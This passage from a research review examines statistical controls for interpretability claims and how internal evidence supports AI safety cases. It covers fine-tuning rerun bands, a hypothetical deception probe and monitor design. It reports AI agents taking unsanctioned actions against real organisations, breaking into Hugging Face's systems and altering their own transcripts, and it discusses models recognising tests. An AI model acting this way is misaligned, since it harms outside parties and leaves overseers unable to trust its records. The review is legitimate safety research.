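where zᵢ and zⱼ are the latents' activations at the end of the text, and only the 2,000 largest products per text count. The graph keeps the 10,000 strongest edges. The distance between two graphs with edge sets E and F is

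D = 1 − |E ∩ F| / |E ∪ F|

which is 0 if the graphs have the same edges and 1 if they share none. The range of distances between reruns of one recipe is its rerun band. A run counts as outside the band if it is farther from the base model than any two reruns are from each other.

| Training | Between reruns | From the base model | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
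| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Preference tuning, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| Preference tuning, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Preference tuning, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

In the first row, SFT replaced about 300 of the base model's 10,000 edges, but two SFT runs also differed from each other by 170–195 edges. The difference between two runs of the same recipe is therefore more than half as large as the difference a single comparison would show. SFT still has a clear effect beyond this variation. The effect of preference tuning is at the edge of its run-to-run range however long the tuning lasts, and the effect of reinforcement learning can't be distinguished from the variation between runs.

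Reinforcement learning still raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%, a much clearer gain than SFT's. A distance within the band doesn't rule out a change that all runs share. The graphs came from general text, where the relevant changes may hardly show. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on function-calling prompts, but the reruns varied too much there to distinguish even SFT's effect.

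### The GPU changes the measurement

The researchers withdrew their claim that the effect of preference tuning grew with training. In their original results, 0, 2 and 4 of the four runs were outside the band at 12, 29 and 60 steps. But the researchers had built the base model's graph on one type of GPU and most of the others on different types. When they rebuilt graphs of the same models on another type, the graphs moved by 0.030–0.037, about as far as a rerun. With every graph built on one type, the counts became 3, 1 and 3.

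They suspect that different GPUs round low-precision numbers differently, which reorders edges near the 10,000 cutoff. If so, much of the rerun band may consist of weak edges that drop in or out after any small disturbance, and the graph may not be sensitive enough to detect small effects of training.

SFT was outside its band under both sets of graphs. It also stood out on three measures that don't use the graph, including CKA. On those measures, between 0 and 3 of the four 29-step preference-tuning runs were outside the band, so whether these runs differ from noise depends on the measure as well as the GPU.

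### A signature that was already in the base model

The range of results across reruns can't show what fine-tuning changed unless researchers also measure the base model. In the graph of one model trained with reinforcement learning, the top 1% of active layer-22 latents received 42.9% of the total edge weight. Randomly reassigning the weights among the base graph's edges gives only about 33%. Someone who examined only the trained model could easily conclude that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's computation in a few features.

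However, the figure for the base model was 42.7%. The matched-base control credits training only with the change in a statistic T:

ΔT = T(trained model) − T(base model)

Here that is 0.2 percentage points. The comparison with random weights showed that the concentration wasn't due to chance, but couldn't show where it came from. The base version of Gemma-2-2B was also highly concentrated, at 34.7%.

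Other statistics can mislead because of how the SAE works. The average number of active latents is a common measure of sparsity, but the Qwen SAE always keeps exactly 50, so training can't change it. Dictionary width also affects measures of concentration. The share of the top 1% of the whole dictionary was 71% in Qwen3-1.7B and 84% in Qwen3-8B, but the larger model's dictionary was twice as wide, so 1% of it covered twice as many latents. When the researchers counted only active latents, the share of the top 1% fell with model size, from 42.7% to 35.2%.

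### How much certainty reruns can give

If fine-tuning changes a model no more than a rerun does, the base model behaves like one more rerun. With k reruns and the base, any of the k + 1 models could be the odd one out by chance, so the probability that it is the base is at most 1/(k + 1).

Take two reruns, A and B, that are 0.036 apart. The base is 0.058 from A and 0.060 from B, so both runs are outside the band. If all three models are interchangeable, any of them could have been the one labelled "base":

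| Model labelled "base" | Its distances to the other two | Distance between the other two | Both outside the band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual base | 0.058, 0.060 | 0.036 | yes |
| A | 0.036, 0.058 | 0.060 | no |
| B | 0.036, 0.060 | 0.058 | no |

One of the three labellings gives the observed result, so chance alone could produce it with a probability of 1/3. The table would still have one "yes" if the base were ten times as far away, and it can never have two. For the base and A both to be odd ones out, the base would have to be farther from B than A is, and A farther from B than the base is, which is impossible.

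Four reruns therefore give a probability of 1 in 5 at best, however large the effect. Reaching the conventional 5% takes 19 reruns. One SFT run's distance from the base was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. That figure measures the size of the effect but can't be converted into a probability, because the six distances in the band come from only four runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, all of which were outside the band, for a bound of 1 in 21.

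Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, the four SFT runs were all farther from the base than the four preference-tuning runs. Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and only two of these separate the groups completely, so the chance of a complete separation would be 1 in 35 if the recipe made no difference. But the SFT runs used a learning rate ten times as high, so the difference may not come from the training method itself.

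The 1/(k + 1) bound also treats the base as another rerun, even though every run starts from it. If each run replaced a different random set of edges, two runs would be about twice as far from each other as from the base. A real change shared by all runs could then move them away from the base without putting them outside the band. For SFT, the size of the effect and its replication in Llama-3.1-8B are at least as persuasive as the probability.

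### A changed graph without a changed mechanism

The graph can change reproducibly even if the model's computation stays much the same. SFT removed some edges that the base model and all the reinforcement-learning runs kept, and most of these led to a single latent that responds to numbers, spaces and markup. Removing the latents that feed it raised its activation by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model, so the influence those edges were supposed to represent was no weaker after SFT.

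Chen and colleagues also ran a larger causal test, whose design they had fixed in advance. They took the layer-14 latents that appeared only in the SFT graph (S) and those that appeared only in the base graph (B). For 4,816 new texts, they replaced each set's contribution with its contribution on another text and measured the change in the model's output, Δ. If SFT had made the S latents more important, this quantity should be positive:

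[Δ(SFT model, S) − Δ(SFT model, B)] − [Δ(base model, S) − Δ(base model, B)]

The S latents clearly mattered to the SFT model. In graphs with 10,000 edges, disrupting them changed its output 12 times as much on average as disrupting random latents with similar activation frequencies, though the median was only 3.5 times. But the quantity above was slightly negative, at −0.016 with 10,000 edges and −0.027 with 5,000. The test was invalid with 2,000 edges because the B latents mattered less to the base model than random ones did.

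The latents that SFT moved in the graph were therefore important, but they were already important before SFT. The researchers dropped the word "rewiring" and claim only that the structure of the graph changed. Even that claim doesn't require the SAE, since a single dictionary of random directions detected the effect of SFT about as clearly.

### From small experiments to production models

The 1/(k + 1) bound is mathematical, so it applies to models of any size, but the measured distances may not generalise. The main experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and an SFT run of 29 steps. The training data contained only function calls, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the SFT signature may be the same kind of bias that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly trained models. Mixing in ordinary chat data and measuring the distance again would test this.

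Model size alone probably doesn't determine whether narrow training leaves a trace, since the 33 organisms included versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. The breadth of the data seems to matter more. But the comparisons with chat models went up to just 8 billion parameters, and they show only that simple methods found little in those models.

Evidence from a production-style pipeline is limited. In Tulu 3, a public series of models based on Llama-3.1-8B, the graph moved by 0.33 during SFT, 0.20 during preference tuning and 0.04–0.09 during reinforcement learning. This is consistent with SFT changing the graph most, but each stage has only one or two public models. The two reinforcement-learning models are 0.10 apart, but they used different algorithms, so that distance isn't a proper measure of run-to-run noise.

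The failure to detect an effect of reinforcement learning is the result that generalises least. The runs in the main experiment were short and rewarded only one fairly simple skill, whereas developers also use long runs on hard mathematical problems. The experiment gives no upper bound on how much those long runs change a model.

Reruns of a large model are expensive, but a developer can't use the band from a small experiment instead. Most of the SFT runs on Qwen3-1.7B trained an adapter with 0.37% as many parameters as the model. When the researchers trained all of the model's parameters on the same data for the same number of steps, the distance between reruns rose from 0.034–0.038 to 0.095–0.126. All four of these full runs were still outside their own band, at 0.308–0.319 from the base model. But if the researchers had used the adapter's band, the ordinary variation between two full runs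 would have looked like a large effect of training.

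## Testing interpretability claims used in AI safety

Developers now use evidence from inside their models to monitor them, investigate incidents and support arguments about risk. Any of the training artifacts described so far could affect that evidence, so each claim needs a test that suits it.

### What safety work takes from inside models

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at doing so than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations could help when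 written reasoning is missing or hard to monitor, provided they detect what researchers think they detect.

Anthropic also used an SAE to assess Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, the SAE took activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network, and its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Failure-First, an AI safety project that analysed the model's system card, reports that internal methods found signs of test awareness in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

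Readable labels alone are weak support for the 29% figure, because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on networks with random weights produce them too. The researchers used gradients to pick out causally important features, but gradients only estimate the effect of an intervention. Training a second SAE with a different seed would show how much the figure depends on the particular set of features the first one learned.

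Investigators also want internal evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Lindsey says the interpretability team worked on this investigation.

In July 2026, AI agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the 91-page report on the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found no mention of "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of those METR evaluated. METR couldn't query the main model involved.

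Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, an analysis of the training process and an alignment assessment. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence, and evidence from the models' internals matters more.

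Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. As capabilities grow, a conclusion that the risk is low will have to rely more on evidence about alignment, whether from the models' internals or elsewhere.

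Researchers can test interpretability methods by using them to audit models with planted goals, though narrow fine-tuning can make a planted goal unrealistically easy to find.

### Eight tests and what they miss

| Test | What it can exclude | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | Structure that comes from the input or architecture | Learned structure that the model doesn't use | Low |
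| Earlier checkpoints | Wrong accounts of when a structure formed or mattered | Effects of the learning-rate schedule, unless someone varies it | Low if checkpoints exist |
| Independent pretraining runs | Peculiarities of one seed or data order | Artifacts that every run of the recipe shares | Very high |
| Matched base and reruns | Differences that predate fine-tuning or arise by chance | Reproducible changes with no function | Several fine-tuning runs |
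| Frequency and exposure matching | Probes that read how common or recent something is | Other properties that go with the label | Low for frequency, but exposure requires training records |
| Rotated axes | Claims that single coordinates are special when they aren't | The cause of any alignment with the axes | Low |
| Ablation with matched random controls | Damage that removing any similar component would do | Backup components, and effects on untested inputs | Low to moderate |
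| New kinds of input | Shortcuts that work only on the original examples | Structure that predicts behaviour without causing it | Moderate, mostly for new examples |

Independent pretraining runs are the hardest to get, but two public collections contain them. MultiBERTs has 25 copies of BERT-base trained with different seeds, and PolyPythias adds nine seeds for each of five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Biderman and colleagues argue that a claim about one numbered neuron is usually too specific, because the neurons involved vary between runs even where the broader mechanism is stable.

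In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories, adding occasional passages that give a secret code and later require the model to repeat it. All six models learned to retrieve the code, but they used different attention heads. In one model, removing four heads from the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect.

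The control heads came from the same layer because layers differ in how much they contribute to the output. Xu's method also removes every head in the relevant layers to set an upper bound on the damage. If removing a few heads does nearly as much damage as removing all of them, those few account for most of the layers' role in the task. The result supports a causal claim about four heads in one model, but only a more general claim, such as that a small group of heads retrieves the code, holds across the six models.

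Testing on new inputs can expose a different weakness. A circuit may depend on the particular examples that researchers used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by repeating the search on many random subsets of the examples. They keep a component if the search selects it in more than a fraction τ of the subsets, exclude it if the search rejects it that often, and otherwise make no decision. If each subset omits every example with probability p, the decisions provably stay the same, with high confidence, after up to

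r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or substitutions. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, that is four edits. Leaving out half the examples instead of 90% gives a guarantee of zero edits, so a useful guarantee requires searching on very small subsets.

The resulting circuits also did better on unfamiliar images, with up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 41% fewer neurons. For the class "African crocodile", the method kept a neuron that responds to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. But the guarantee covers changes to the researchers' examples, not to the model's training, so the method would certify a leftover from early training if it appeared in every subset.

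### A deception probe under each control

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model in two stages, first to answer customers honestly about one set of invented products, then to mislead them about another set. A researcher trains a probe on transcripts from both stages and reports that it detects deception with 96% accuracy, a hypothetical figure.

The deceptive transcripts differ from the honest ones in two other ways. They concern products the model learned about later, and they contain more rare words. Suppose the probe's score is

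score = 0.5d + 0.8s + 0.4w + noise

Here d is +1 for a deceptive transcript and −1 for an honest one. The variables s and w are +1 for the later stage and −1 for the earlier one, where s is the stage the product comes from and w is the stage the wording is typical of. The noise is standard normal, and the probe reports deception if the score is positive. In the original data, d, s and w always agree, so the average score is 1.7 away from the cutoff, which gives 96% accuracy.

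| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 96% |
| New probe on a network with random weights | 66% |
| Original probe, wording and word frequency matched | 90% |
| Original probe, stage balanced as well | 64% |
| New probe trained on balanced transcripts | 73% |
| The same in five reruns of the fine-tuning | 70–76% |
| The same in the model before either stage | 71% |
| New probe on a different kind of deception | 61% |

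The random network scores 66% because it can still distinguish the wording. Rewriting all the transcripts in one neutral style sets w to 0, and the original probe then scores 90%. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that the probe mostly detects deception.

Balancing the stages requires new transcripts, with lies about early products and honest answers about late ones. The original probe is still 90% accurate on late lies and early honest answers. On early lies and late honest answers, the stage signal outweighs the deception signal and accuracy falls to 38%, which brings the average to 64%. A new probe trained on balanced transcripts does better because the stage no longer helps predict lies.

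The model from before fine-tuning scores 71%, which is within the range of the reruns, so there is no evidence that fine-tuning created the signal. It wouldn't be surprising if the signal came from pretraining, since pretraining text contains plenty of lies. A checkpoint from between the two stages would be a poor comparison for the original probe, because the early products would already be familiar and the late ones new. A direction for familiarity can therefore also track training order.

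To test whether the model uses the signal, the researcher removes the new probe's direction from the activations. The share of test conversations in which the model misleads customers falls from 40% to 38%. Removing random directions with similar variance gives 37–41%, so the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses this direction to deceive, though other directions may serve the same function.

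The 61% comes from 200 transcripts in which the model hides a mistake in a software task. The 95% confidence interval is about 54–68%, so the probe probably does better than chance, but not well enough to rely on.

The evidence still supports the claim that the model's activations contain some information about whether an answer about a product is misleading, beyond what can be predicted from the answer's wording and the model's training stage. There is no support for the claims that fine-tuning created this information, that the model uses it to deceive, or that the probe detects deception in general.

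Real results would be harder to interpret. For example, if late products also had rarer names, wording and stage would overlap, so the drop in accuracy from adding each control would depend on the order in which the controls were added.

### Four standards of proof

Researchers disagree about which of these tests matter most. Those who rely on causal intervention give the most weight to the ablation. In causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, researchers judge an explanation only by the effects of interventions, regardless of how training produced the activations. A researcher with this view would not need reruns or old checkpoints to reject the probe as an account of how the model deceives.

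Causal testing is a reasonable standard for claims about the mechanism of one finished model. It is less useful for judging a lie-detection monitor, which only has to respond to lies and doesn't have to read the part of the network that causes them. Causal tests also need controls, because a flexible enough map between a network and a proposed mechanism can pass them even when the network is random.

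Biderman and colleagues would first ask why the model developed the signal. They want researchers to make predictions before an experiment and then vary the training. In one study they cite, researchers noticed that language models develop internal syntactic structure suddenly, and changed the timing to confirm that this development led to a later jump in grammatical ability. An equivalent test for the deception probe would repeat the fine-tuning with the stages reversed. If the original procedure mostly finds a signal of the training stage, a probe trained on the first model should do badly on the second, assuming the direction carries over between runs.

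That experiment would have exposed the problem with the 96% figure, but it takes much longer than an ablation, and a developer may need a monitor now. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term safeguards are often necessary, but argue that patching finished models cannot prevent recurring failures such as jailbreaks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats findings as statistical hypotheses that researchers should test against explicit alternatives, which here are wording, training stage and chance. Researchers should also report how many layers, probe types and datasets they tried, since the best of 50 probes will look better than a typical one.

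Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices can matter. The study searched for circuits in GPT-2 small that complete a sentence with the right name, the same task that Li and Subramani used. Mahale took every setting from published software and turned each circuit into a short statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act, such as that the behaviour depends on many components in early layers. If n_c of N analyses produce statement c, the chance that two analyses disagree is

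F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

F is the chance that two analyses picked at random disagree. If six analyses point to early layers and four to late layers, F is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%. In Mahale's 7,561 usable analyses, F was 73%. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers (41% of analyses), and the next most common attributed it to late layers (28%). Mahale proposes filing such evidence only if a large majority of analyses agree, and even an 80% threshold would exclude these results.

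How researchers score circuits was the most influential choice, but standardising it reduced disagreement only to 59%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, analyses still disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the circuits contain some information.

The 73% probably overstates the problem for a careful analyst. More than half of the planned analyses produced no circuit that met the threshold, and 52% of the remaining analyses used the same scoring method. Different settings may also measure slightly different things, in which case disagreement isn't always an error. The study also covered only one small model and one task. It is still good evidence that a regulatory filing shouldn't rely on a single circuit analysis.

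The last standard is usefulness, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team argues for choosing problems by their importance for the safe development of advanced AI. Its opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested. Barez and colleagues describe the team's approach as focused on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real safety problem.

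By this standard, the deception probe should catch lies that a cheaper monitor misses. Suppose that one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe is equally accurate on honest and deceptive ones. At 73% accuracy, it would raise about 370 false alarms for every lie it catches. At 96%, it would still raise about 42. At either accuracy, the probe might help reviewers decide what to read first, but its flags could not justify blocking a transcript automatically.

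A pragmatist might even keep the original probe if the model lied only about late products. But the probe would fail if the model began to lie about early ones, so a pragmatist also has reason to care what the probe detects.

The four positions often concern different claims about the probe, so they can all be right. They conflict when compute and staff time are limited. An advocate of causal tests would spend them on interventions, while Biderman and colleagues would retrain the model. Someone who treats findings as statistical hypotheses would run more comparisons and analyses, and a pragmatist would collect realistic lies.

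For a monitor on a single model, testing on realistic lies is probably the best use of effort, because it measures the errors that matter in use. The pragmatic standard is harder to apply to a claim that a model has no unknown misalignment, since nobody has labelled examples of a problem they haven't found. Researchers then have to rely on planted flaws. Experiments on training, of the kind Biderman and colleagues recommend, are the best way to find out whether planted flaws resemble those from ordinary training.

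### Who can run the tests

Developers usually train a frontier model once and keep its checkpoints private. Access therefore determines which tests are possible:

| Access | Tests |
|---|---|
| Queries only | New inputs, if the developer runs the probe on them |
| Downloadable weights | Untrained baseline, rotated axes, ablation, approximate frequency matching, and reruns of the outsider's own fine-tuning |
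| Developer's checkpoints, data and training code | Earlier checkpoints, exposure matching, and reruns of the original fine-tuning |
| Compute for several full training runs | Independent pretraining runs |

Outsiders with a model's weights can therefore do a lot, including retraining an SAE with a new seed. But the companies that make the strongest public models don't release their weights, so outsiders depend on these developers for almost every test in the table.

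Even a developer is unlikely to pretrain a frontier model five times just to test a probe. It could repeat the fine-tuning, which takes much less compute, though a conventional significance test against the base model would need 19 reruns. It could also pretrain several small models with the same recipe. If those models agreed, the finding would be more credible, but this wouldn't show that it holds in the large model.

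Another option has to be planned before training. A developer could add claims about an invented world to the pretraining data at recorded times, some true in that world and some contradicted elsewhere in it. Researchers could later check whether a truth probe responds to a claim's truth or to when the model learned it. This would add little to the cost of a training run.

Developers also have to keep the model. Henry notes that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told METR that the main model wasn't available even to OpenAI's own researchers. Without the weights or saved activations, no one can test what happened inside the model.

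External reviewers have more access than the public, but the amount varies. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR's earlier review (2026) of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 also used nonpublic evidence shared by Anthropic.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned the pace of research, not interpretability. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this protected information that could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the argument depends on evidence they can't see.

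Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that a lack of transparency about evidence of risk is a more serious problem while the science is young. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Researchers can't develop good standards if they have to rely on judgements whose basis is hidden. The same applies to probes and SAE features, since an auditor can confirm that a developer ran a probe but can't say what a good score means without agreed controls.

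For each internal finding that supports a safety claim, a report should therefore disclose:

- the exact claim, such as whether the model represents something or also uses it
- where the positive and negative examples came from, and at which training stage the model learned about their subjects
- how many tools, layers, seeds and settings the researchers tried
- the results of each control, including failures, with the range across reruns
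- which tests the developer didn't run, and why
- which results reviewers saw but the public can't

Most of this information would reveal little about how to build a more capable model. If the order and content of training stages are commercially sensitive, the developer could give them to a reviewer and publish only whether the probe's examples were balanced across stages. Published examples could also end up in the training data of later models. A developer could keep the test examples private and still publish how it built them and how the probe scored.
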